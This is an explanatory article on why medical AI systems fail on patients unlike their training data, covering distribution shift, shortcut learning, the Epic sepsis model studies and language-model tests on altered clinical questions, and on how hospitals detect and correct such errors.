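# When medical AI fails on unfamiliar patients: why the errors recur, and how hospitals detect, investigate and correct them

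## What medical AI systems learn, and what counts as an unfamiliar patient

Medical AI systems are computer programs that use patterns in earlier patients' data to estimate something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying. Developers supply many past cases with known answers, rather than writing the medical rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs fit those cases. The program then tends to work well on people who resemble the earlier patients. Hospitals also see patients who differ from them, such as someone whose disease appears in none of the past cases or an ordinary patient scanned on a new machine.

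Errors on unfamiliar patients tend to recur because the system treats similar patients in much the same way. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) adopts the term "failure mode" for errors that recur under particular conditions, often with similar consequences. A hospital that finds a failure mode has to identify the other patients it has affected, and restrict or withdraw the system while staff investigate the cause. It also has to tell the vendor (the company that supplies and updates the system) and, where the law requires it, the regulator. It should return the system to use only after checking that the correction works.

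### Three kinds of system

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied one that scores chest X-rays for 14 abnormalities. Their 239,235 X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario.

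Risk scores use health records instead. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built one from the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, it uses 91 items, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and administrative details, to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers simulated its use on past admissions, so no ward acted on its output.

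A language model that advises clinicians has no such fixed list of inputs and outputs. A doctor might type that a 70-year-old woman on a blood thinner has become confused after a fall, and ask which diagnoses to rule out first. The model writes its reply word by word. It learned to do this by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, and then from further training on examples and ratings of good answers. Hospitals can rarely inspect that text, so it is hard to tell whose cases it includes.

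### What a test on held-out patients establishes

For the classifier and the risk score, training has a compact mathematical form, which Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, set out. Call the patient's data x, the true condition y, and the program f, so that f(x) is its prediction. A loss function L measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. Training picks the f with the smallest average loss over the n patients at hand:

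average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

A hospital wants an AI system with a small average loss over future patients. No one can compute that average, so developers use the average over past patients instead, which is sound only if future patients come from the same population.

A flexible program can fit chance features of its training cases so closely that it performs badly on other patients, which statisticians call overfitting. Developers guard against this by keeping some patients' data out of training. Castro, Walker and Glocker describe the usual three-way split in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020): a training set to fit the program, a validation set to monitor progress during training, and a test set to measure accuracy afterward. Developers who repeatedly use the test set while still changing the program get an unrealistic estimate of its accuracy.

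Developers usually split the data at random, so the test patients attended the same hospitals in the same years as the training patients and were imaged on the same scanners. Accuracy measured on the test patients is therefore an estimate only for further patients from the same source.

Dockès and colleagues describe a million-dollar contest in 2017 in which competitors predicted from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. A winning entry could score well on held-out scans from that dataset but mistake signs of another disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital. A second, independently collected dataset is a useful check, but it may lack the same kinds of patients. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit, for example, they will be missing from every study.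 Subasri and colleagues used a harder test than a random split, training on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and testing on those from 2019 and 2020, though all came from the same seven hospitals.

### Measures of accuracy

Most of these systems produce a number and flag the patient if it is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

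AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a system's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the system scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC measures only ranking, so a score that put every patient's risk ten times too low would have the same AUROC as a correct one. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal that error. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Positive predictive value is the share of a system's positive results that are correct, which is what a doctor looking at a flag most wants to know.

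None of these measures applies directly to a language model's free text. Someone must first decide what counts as a correct answer, such as one that includes the true diagnosis among its first three suggestions, and the resulting score depends on that decision.

A medical AI system's measured accuracy often falls when it is used at a different hospital. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on data from outside the original source. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUROC, a large drop given that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

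### Four ways in which patients can differ from the training data

Statisticians write the data as a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination of patient data and true condition. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

A diagnostic model tries to estimate P(y | x), the probability of the condition y given the data x. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) sorts shifts by which factor changes. Castro and colleagues add a variable, z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image x measures imperfectly. This lets them separate a change in the patients from a change in the scanner.

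The patients themselves may differ from those in the training data, for example in age, diet or genetics. The mix of patients, P(x), then changes, while the relationship between their characteristics and the outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. A model can still fail if it was too simple to capture that relationship across the whole range of patients, or if its training data left out part of the range. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked. Models trained on younger participants did worse on older ones. Developers can sometimes compensate by giving more weight to under-represented cases, but this can't make up for a group that is missing entirely, such as women in a dataset of men. Direction can also matter, as Subasri and colleagues found in Toronto, where models transferred from academic to community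 hospitals but not from community to academic ones.

Data acquisition may differ while the patients stay the same, which changes P(x | z). It may also change along with the patients. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed with a high-resolution research scanner and mostly younger men, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. If image quality and cancer risk were also correlated in the training data, the model may use image quality as a sign of cancer (an instance of shortcut learning). Changes in acquisition can affect health records too. At one Toronto hospital, a change in how many D-dimer tests (a blood test for clots) staff ordered was enough to shift the data, but when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, used to detect heart damage, there was no detectable shift.

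Third, the disease can become rarer or more common but look the same in those who have it. P(y) then changes while P(x | y) stays the same. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) changes too, so the same X-ray now implies a different risk.

Finally, the relationship between a finding and the outcome may change for reasons other than prevalence. Castro and colleagues distinguish between centres grading the same image by different rules and the disease appearing differently in the body. Neither problem has a general correction, and differences in grading may force staff to relabel the data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with milder illness stayed away from hospital and those admitted were at higher risk. Models that forecast the number of inpatients had learned a relationship that no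 longer held. This was also drift, which is distribution shift that develops after a system goes into use.

Moving a model between hospitals usually involves several of these types of shift at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model at new sites and judged all the types in Castro's scheme relevant. In the test data from Duke, where the model originated, 36 of 78 masses were malignant. At Emory, where patients were younger, 27 of 103 were malignant, and in a third dataset with older patients, 447 of 449 were.

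These distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one kind of change does not work for another. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that recalibrating the outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but may make calibration much worse if the cause was a new scanner. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike fail when the change is in prevalence.

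### A worked example: the same model, a rarer disease

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers tested it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and a hospital now uses it for screening, where 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (90% of them) | 180 | 18 |
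| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False flags (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

The model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC have not changed, but the share of its flags that are correct has fallen from about two in three in the clinic to about one in six in screening.

The model also becomes miscalibrated. A patient to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 50% risk in the clinic would have a true risk of about 7.5% in the screening group, because the patient's odds fall in proportion to the overall odds of disease. Dockès and colleagues note that developers can correct this with Bayes' rule, without retraining the model. The calculation assumes that P(x | y) stays fixed, which is probably optimistic. People who come for screening often have earlier and less pronounced disease than people in a specialist clinic,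 so sensitivity would fall too.

Both effects can be seen in a system used at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that the system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.831 in the original test to 0.653 at the hospital. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training data and 27.9% of the hospital's films. If the original test had the same mix as the training data, and sensitivity and specificity were equal and unchanged, the lower share of abnormal films alone would reduce F1 to about 0.74, roughly half of the drop. Something else accounts for the rest. Many of the missed films showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46% of the training examples carried that label.

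### One unfamiliar patient, or a changed population

An out-of-distribution (OOD) patient is one whose data differ from the training data enough that the system's measured accuracy may not apply. Distribution shift is a change across a whole group of patients, and either can occur without the other. If the average age at a clinic rises by ten years, the population has shifted, but every patient may still resemble those in the training data if it included many 80-year-olds. A single child at a hospital for adults barely changes the hospital's statistics but may be quite unlike anyone in the training data. Comparing this month's patients with last year's therefore cannot establish that a particular patient is similar to those in the training data.

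No fixed line separates OOD patients from the rest. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who could draw one in advance would already have a perfect OOD detector (a method that scores how unfamiliar a patient's data are and flags cases above a set threshold). Researchers instead grade how far data depart from what the model was trained on. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on one type of brain MRI. The mildest departure is the same type of scan from a scanner withheld from training. Brains with strokes or large tumours are "near" OOD, and MRI scans of the heart or abdomen are "far" OOD. The paper also classes CT scans of the same people as near OOD. Their diagnoses are unchanged, but brain shrinkage is harder to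 see on CT and the researchers expected the model to be unreliable, so the grading rests partly on a judgement about likely error.

A classifier is certain to misdiagnose an unfamiliar patient if the right diagnosis is not on its list and it has no way to abstain. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 contest in classifying skin lesions, where the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average success rate across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult.

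In other cases, how easily a change can be detected is only loosely related to how much performance falls. When COVID-19 reached Mississauga, a statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change in the chest X-rays, with some delay, but the classifier's AUROC hardly changed. However, Kore and colleagues averaged the AUROC over all 14 abnormalities, which may have hidden changes in single ones, as such averages did in their other experiments. Anthony and colleagues tested classifiers trained only on skin photographs without ink markings on photographs that had them. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, but how readily a standard OOD detector identified each colour was only weakly related to the accuracy lost (a correlation of 0.39, across a handful of colours).

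Medical AI systems can also fail on familiar patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) observes that some inputs from the training population are inherently ambiguous, and that a classifier may misclassify an unfamiliar input with high confidence. An image of early pneumonia that two radiologists would read differently may closely resemble hundreds of images in the training set. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity would not flag it, but the classifier could still misclassify it and similar images, forming an error cluster.

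## How models fail on patients unlike their training data

Training favours any pattern that predicts the right answer in past cases, even one unrelated to the disease. If the pattern doesn't hold for other patients, the model will make errors on them. Developers don't choose these patterns directly and often can't list them afterwards, so researchers found most of the failures below by testing finished models on new patients.

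### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't part of the disease. The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the other two. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out films from those two sources, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. Another network correctly identified which of the two training hospitals a film came from more than 99.9% of the time.

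Knowing which hospital a film came from was almost enough to score well. About 92% of the test films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A program could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai film the same high score and every NIH film the same low one. It would rank a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). The two would tie in another 25% of pairs, which count half, so the AUROC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked films this way.

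They then resampled the films so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, and the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on held-out films. When they made pneumonia ten times more common at one hospital than at the other, the classifier's score rose on the held-out films but not in Indiana.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had the same weakness in a more extreme form. Their developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and those of everyone else from another, so a model could separate the two groups by any difference between the collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such classifiers were close to perfect on held-out films and much worse on films from elsewhere. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted text markers and image edges as well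 as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at a second hospital can miss a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. For example, if both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognizes portable films will look accurate at both.

Researchers can also expose a shortcut by removing it from the test set. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on ordinary hip X-rays. When they matched the X-rays with and without fractures on patient characteristics and on details of the hospital process, such as the scanner used, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to guessing.

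### Diseases and patients that are rare in training

Training minimizes the average loss across all patients in the data, and a small group contributes little to that average. If a type of patient makes up 0.5% of the training data, getting every one of them wrong adds only half a percentage point to the model's overall error rate. Developers may never notice these errors, because the test set usually contains the same small share of such patients.

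In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built a test set to measure this problem in skin disease. Its 656 photographs from Stanford clinics have biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and cover dark skin much better than earlier collections. Three existing algorithms had AUROCs roughly a third lower than in their original tests, and they did particularly badly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists reading the photographs also did worse on these cases. This affects training too, because dermatologists' opinions often serve as the "known answers" in larger datasets, and those answers are then least reliable for the kinds of patients with the fewest examples.

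### New scanners and image processing

A model can make many more errors on scans from a new type of machine, even when the patients have the same diseases as before. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses three-dimensional scans of the retina to classify how urgently a patient needs a specialist. The system made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of patients scanned on the type of machine used in training, and for 46.6% (54 of 116) of those scanned on another manufacturer's machine.

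Their system had two parts, which made the cause of the errors easier to find. One network turned the raw scan into a map of tissues, and a second used the map to reach a diagnosis. The researchers retrained the first network with labelled scans from the new machine and left the second as it was. Errors on the new machine dropped to 4 of 116 patients. The second network could still diagnose eye disease from a good map, but the first had been producing bad maps from the new machine's scans. Most image classifiers go from pixels to diagnosis in one step, so staff can't easily tell whether an error arose in reading the scan or in diagnosing the disease.

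The software between the scanner and the model can have a similar effect. It crops and resizes each image and adjusts its contrast, and an update may change the pixel values the model receives while the image still looks normal to a radiologist.

### Inputs that record what clinicians did

Health records reflect both the patient's condition and the decisions of the people providing care. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test predicted the patient's survival better than the result did. A blood test ordered in the middle of the night usually means that someone is worried about the patient. A model can use that worry to make predictions, but it then has much less information about patients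 nobody is worried about yet.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the most closely studied case. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' record software. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

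In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the development data. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. They identified sepsis by combining public-health surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the recommended range, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

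Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognize and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. Because both the patients and the definition changed, the two AUROCs can't show how much accuracy the model lost from the change in patients alone.

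Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals should do first, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. The point about tuning is fair, but the threshold can't explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients.

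Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, meaning patients with sepsis whom it flagged and who hadn't received antibiotics before onset or within three hours of it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, but such an association can't separate the model's effect from other changes in care.

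### How much the sepsis model depended on doctors' suspicions

A later study at the same hospital tested directly whether the model was following the doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They scored the model three times on these patients, each time discarding more of its later predictions:

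| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score, which would then appear to predict the sepsis. The model did no better than chance on patients nobody had begun to treat, who stood to gain most from a warning.

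Another possible explanation is that earlier predictions are harder because the record contains less. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when treatment started and 79 when the criteria were met. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Sparse records therefore probably account for much of the drop, and dependence on doctors' orders for the rest.

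The choice of label can similarly build care practice into a model, which can then predict the label accurately but be wrong about who is sick. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an algorithm that used spending on patients as a stand-in for how much care they needed and systematically underestimated illness among Black patients.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests of the sepsis model on 922,754 patients or encounters and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between sites. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Michigan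 switched the alert off in 2020 after the arrival of COVID-19 changed its mix of patients.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organizations still used the original.

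In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran unseen on the same patients, allowing an unusually direct comparison. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better at every site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90, so its accuracy didn't come only from picking up on those orders.

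The sites still differed considerably:

| Revised model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

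The model did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Patients who develop sepsis later, on a ward, often have other serious illnesses that produce similar signs, and earlier research had found their cases harder to predict. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss a very different share of cases. Michigan reached 60% sensitivity at a score of 14, so MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would have caught less than 60% of the cases there.

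The last row of the table shows a limit on the results. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated could not count as a miss. Staff could also see the new alerts, which may have prompted the orders that then counted as evidence of sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which is some evidence against this last concern.

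All four health systems had tuned the model first. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals around Boston in silent mode, running it on live data without showing staff the output. The AUROC over 31,951 hospitalizations was 0.86, similar to the tuned results. They calculated it from each patient's highest score, as such studies usually do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay.

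Doctors on a ward, however, see one score at a time and don't know when sepsis will begin. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over twelve hours, but these aren't directly comparable. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis starts, didn't raise the model's AUROC.

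The Boston data also show that a model can have a good AUROC in a group where the condition is rare and still miss most cases. Among patients under 34, only 0.7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis. The AUROC for this group was 0.87, but at the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model caught only 35% of their cases. In patients over 69, it caught 67% but also flagged about a third of those without sepsis.

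### Why confidence gives little warning

A hospital might hope that a model would at least be unsure about patients unlike any in its training data. Often it isn't. Take a logistic model with a single input x, such as a laboratory value on some convenient scale:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 4))

The expression 2x − 4 is called the logit. At x = 2 the logit is 0 and the model gives a 50% chance of disease. At x = 3 the logit is 2 and the chance is 88%. Suppose no training patient had a value above 3, and a new patient has a value of 10. The logit is 16, and the model gives a chance of disease above 99.9999%, even though it has no data on anyone like this patient. A value of 10 might come from a different disease or a contaminated sample. The model extends the line it fitted between 0 and 3, so its confidence depends on how far the patient's value is from 2, where the chance is 50%, and the distance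 from the nearest training patient isn't part of the formula.

Many neural networks behave similarly. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) studied a common type that amounts to many linear functions joined at their edges. They proved that far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, only one of these functions applies and the network's confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have an upper limit, so a real scan can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the proof doesn't establish how confident a network will be about a particular strange image. The predictions of tree models, such as Epic's revised one, level off instead. These models treat a value beyond the training range like the most extreme values they were trained on. This is safer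 in some cases, but the prediction still gives no sign that the value is new.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model's scores are accurate for unfamiliar patients, because developers measure calibration on patients similar to those in training. Even if a score is accurate for those patients, the same score may not be accurate for an unfamiliar one.

A classifier can miss many diagnoses while its average confidence is high, even on familiar images. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated 42,918 test X-rays slightly and measured how much each one's internal representation (the list of numbers a network computes from an image) changed. In the quarter that changed least, one classifier found 83% of collapsed lungs, after an adjustment to make the condition equally common in the groups compared.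 In the quarter that changed most, it found 54%, but its average confidence was higher (90% against 77%). Most of that extra confidence came from X-rays without a collapsed lung. On X-rays that did show one, confidence was slightly lower in the quarter that changed most (78% against 82%). Average confidence was therefore a poor guide to how many cases the classifier would miss, but the result doesn't show that it was especially confident about the ones it missed.

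### Language models on altered and atypical cases

Outsiders can rarely tell which patients are unfamiliar to a language model, so researchers often alter a familiar question instead. If the model worked out its original answer from the facts of the case, a medically irrelevant change should have little effect on that answer.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions of the kind used in medical licensing exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. All six models they tested did worse on the altered questions. The smallest drops were 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for OpenAI's o3-mini, both "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama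 3.3 70B dropped 38 points, from 81% to 43%. The other three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the original scores overstated what the models could do, but the cause of the drop is less clear. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every alternative, which is harder than recognizing a correct diagnosis. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the study didn't test any. With only 68 questions, each one is worth about 1.5 percentage points.

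In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both models and physicians on 100 questions they had written, in which a familiar pattern suggests one answer but an unusual detail rules it out. Models including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini did worse than the physicians and were overconfident in their answers. These questions come closer to the worry about atypical patients, whose cases resemble common ones except for the detail that matters. But they were written to make models fail, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models would fail on a hospital's own patients.

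Newer models have also had trouble with altered images. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested systems including GPT-5 on medical questions with images. The systems often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed an image needed to work it out, presumably by using clues in the text. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the image with one that fitted a wrong option.

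Extra information can also mislead a model when all of it is true. In *ActiveMedAgent*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 175 cases in which a language model got the diagnosis wrong when given all the information, but a system that chose which test results to show the same model got it right. They also caution that a model's stated confidence is not calibrated.

Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models in these tests. The reasoning models' scores fell less than the others', which suggests that later systems may cope better with reworded questions. But a high score on a published set is weak evidence of that, because the questions may have been included in the model's training text, so a fair test of a new model needs newly altered cases.

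Few studies measure how a language model's advice affects patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review which found that 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomized trials using real patient data. They also describe an evaluation at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). The harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of those visits. In 118 visits, the model fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. None of these results are reported separately for unusual patients, and a trial average could hide harm to a small group.

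### Whether larger and more varied training data help

In several of the cases above, adding the missing kind of patient or scan largely fixed the problem. Retraining on scans from the second machine cut the retinal system's error rate from 46.6% to 3.4%. Daneshjou and colleagues closed the performance gap between light and dark skin by training the algorithms further on their own varied photographs. These repairs were much easier because both groups already knew what was missing.

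Broad training beforehand can reduce how much new data a hospital needs. In *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a large collection of everyday photographs and then on unlabelled medical images, before teaching them any diagnoses. In new clinical settings, these networks matched conventionally trained ones after retraining on 1% to 33% as much local data.

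Epic's revised model also improved, but Epic changed the model type and added local tuning at the same time, so its results don't isolate the effect of the data. The Boston test suggests that local tuning wasn't needed for a high AUROC per patient, at least at those three hospitals.

Training on data from more hospitals can also make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on data from one hospital and then from two, using four public datasets and nine diagnoses. In 43% of the combinations, the classifier trained on both hospitals was less accurate for its worst-served group of patients. The cause was the shortcut that Zech and colleagues had found in 2018. When a disease is more common at one hospital, a classifier trained on both can use the look of that hospital's images as a sign of the disease, which a classifier trained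 on a single hospital's data cannot learn to do.

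## Why the same error recurs in similar patients

Most image classifiers and risk scores stop changing once training ends. The same scan produces the same score every time, and similar scans usually produce similar scores. If a model is wrong about one patient because of a feature in that patient's data, it will probably be wrong about the next patient with that feature. The error persists across similar patients until someone changes the model, its threshold or the way staff use its output.

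The logistic model from the previous section, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 4)), gives similar patients similar risks. Predicted risk rises fastest at x = 2, at a rate of 0.5 per unit of x, so two patients whose laboratory values differ by 0.1 can differ in predicted risk by at most 5 percentage points. Suppose a certain drug raises this value in people without the disease. Two such patients on the drug, with values of 3.0 and 3.1, would get risks of 88% and 90%, and both predictions would be wrong. The model would make the same error for the next such patient because its formula does not include the outcomes of earlier predictions.

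A large neural network's output can change sharply with small differences in its input, so two images that look alike to a radiologist may get quite different scores. The similarity that matters is in the features the model uses, which may not be the ones a doctor would notice. Patients whose scores are near the threshold can also fall on either side of it. A model that repeatedly fails on a group of similar patients therefore still gets some of them right, and a doctor who sees a few correct results may wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

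### How language models and clinicians differ

A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. There are still kinds of patients it tends to get wrong, but for them a wrong answer is likely rather than certain. Suppose a model misses the diagnosis on 70% of runs for patients with a particular unusual presentation. A doctor who asks three times has about a 66% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, but will often have to choose between conflicting answers. If the miss rate is 98%, that chance falls to about 6%.

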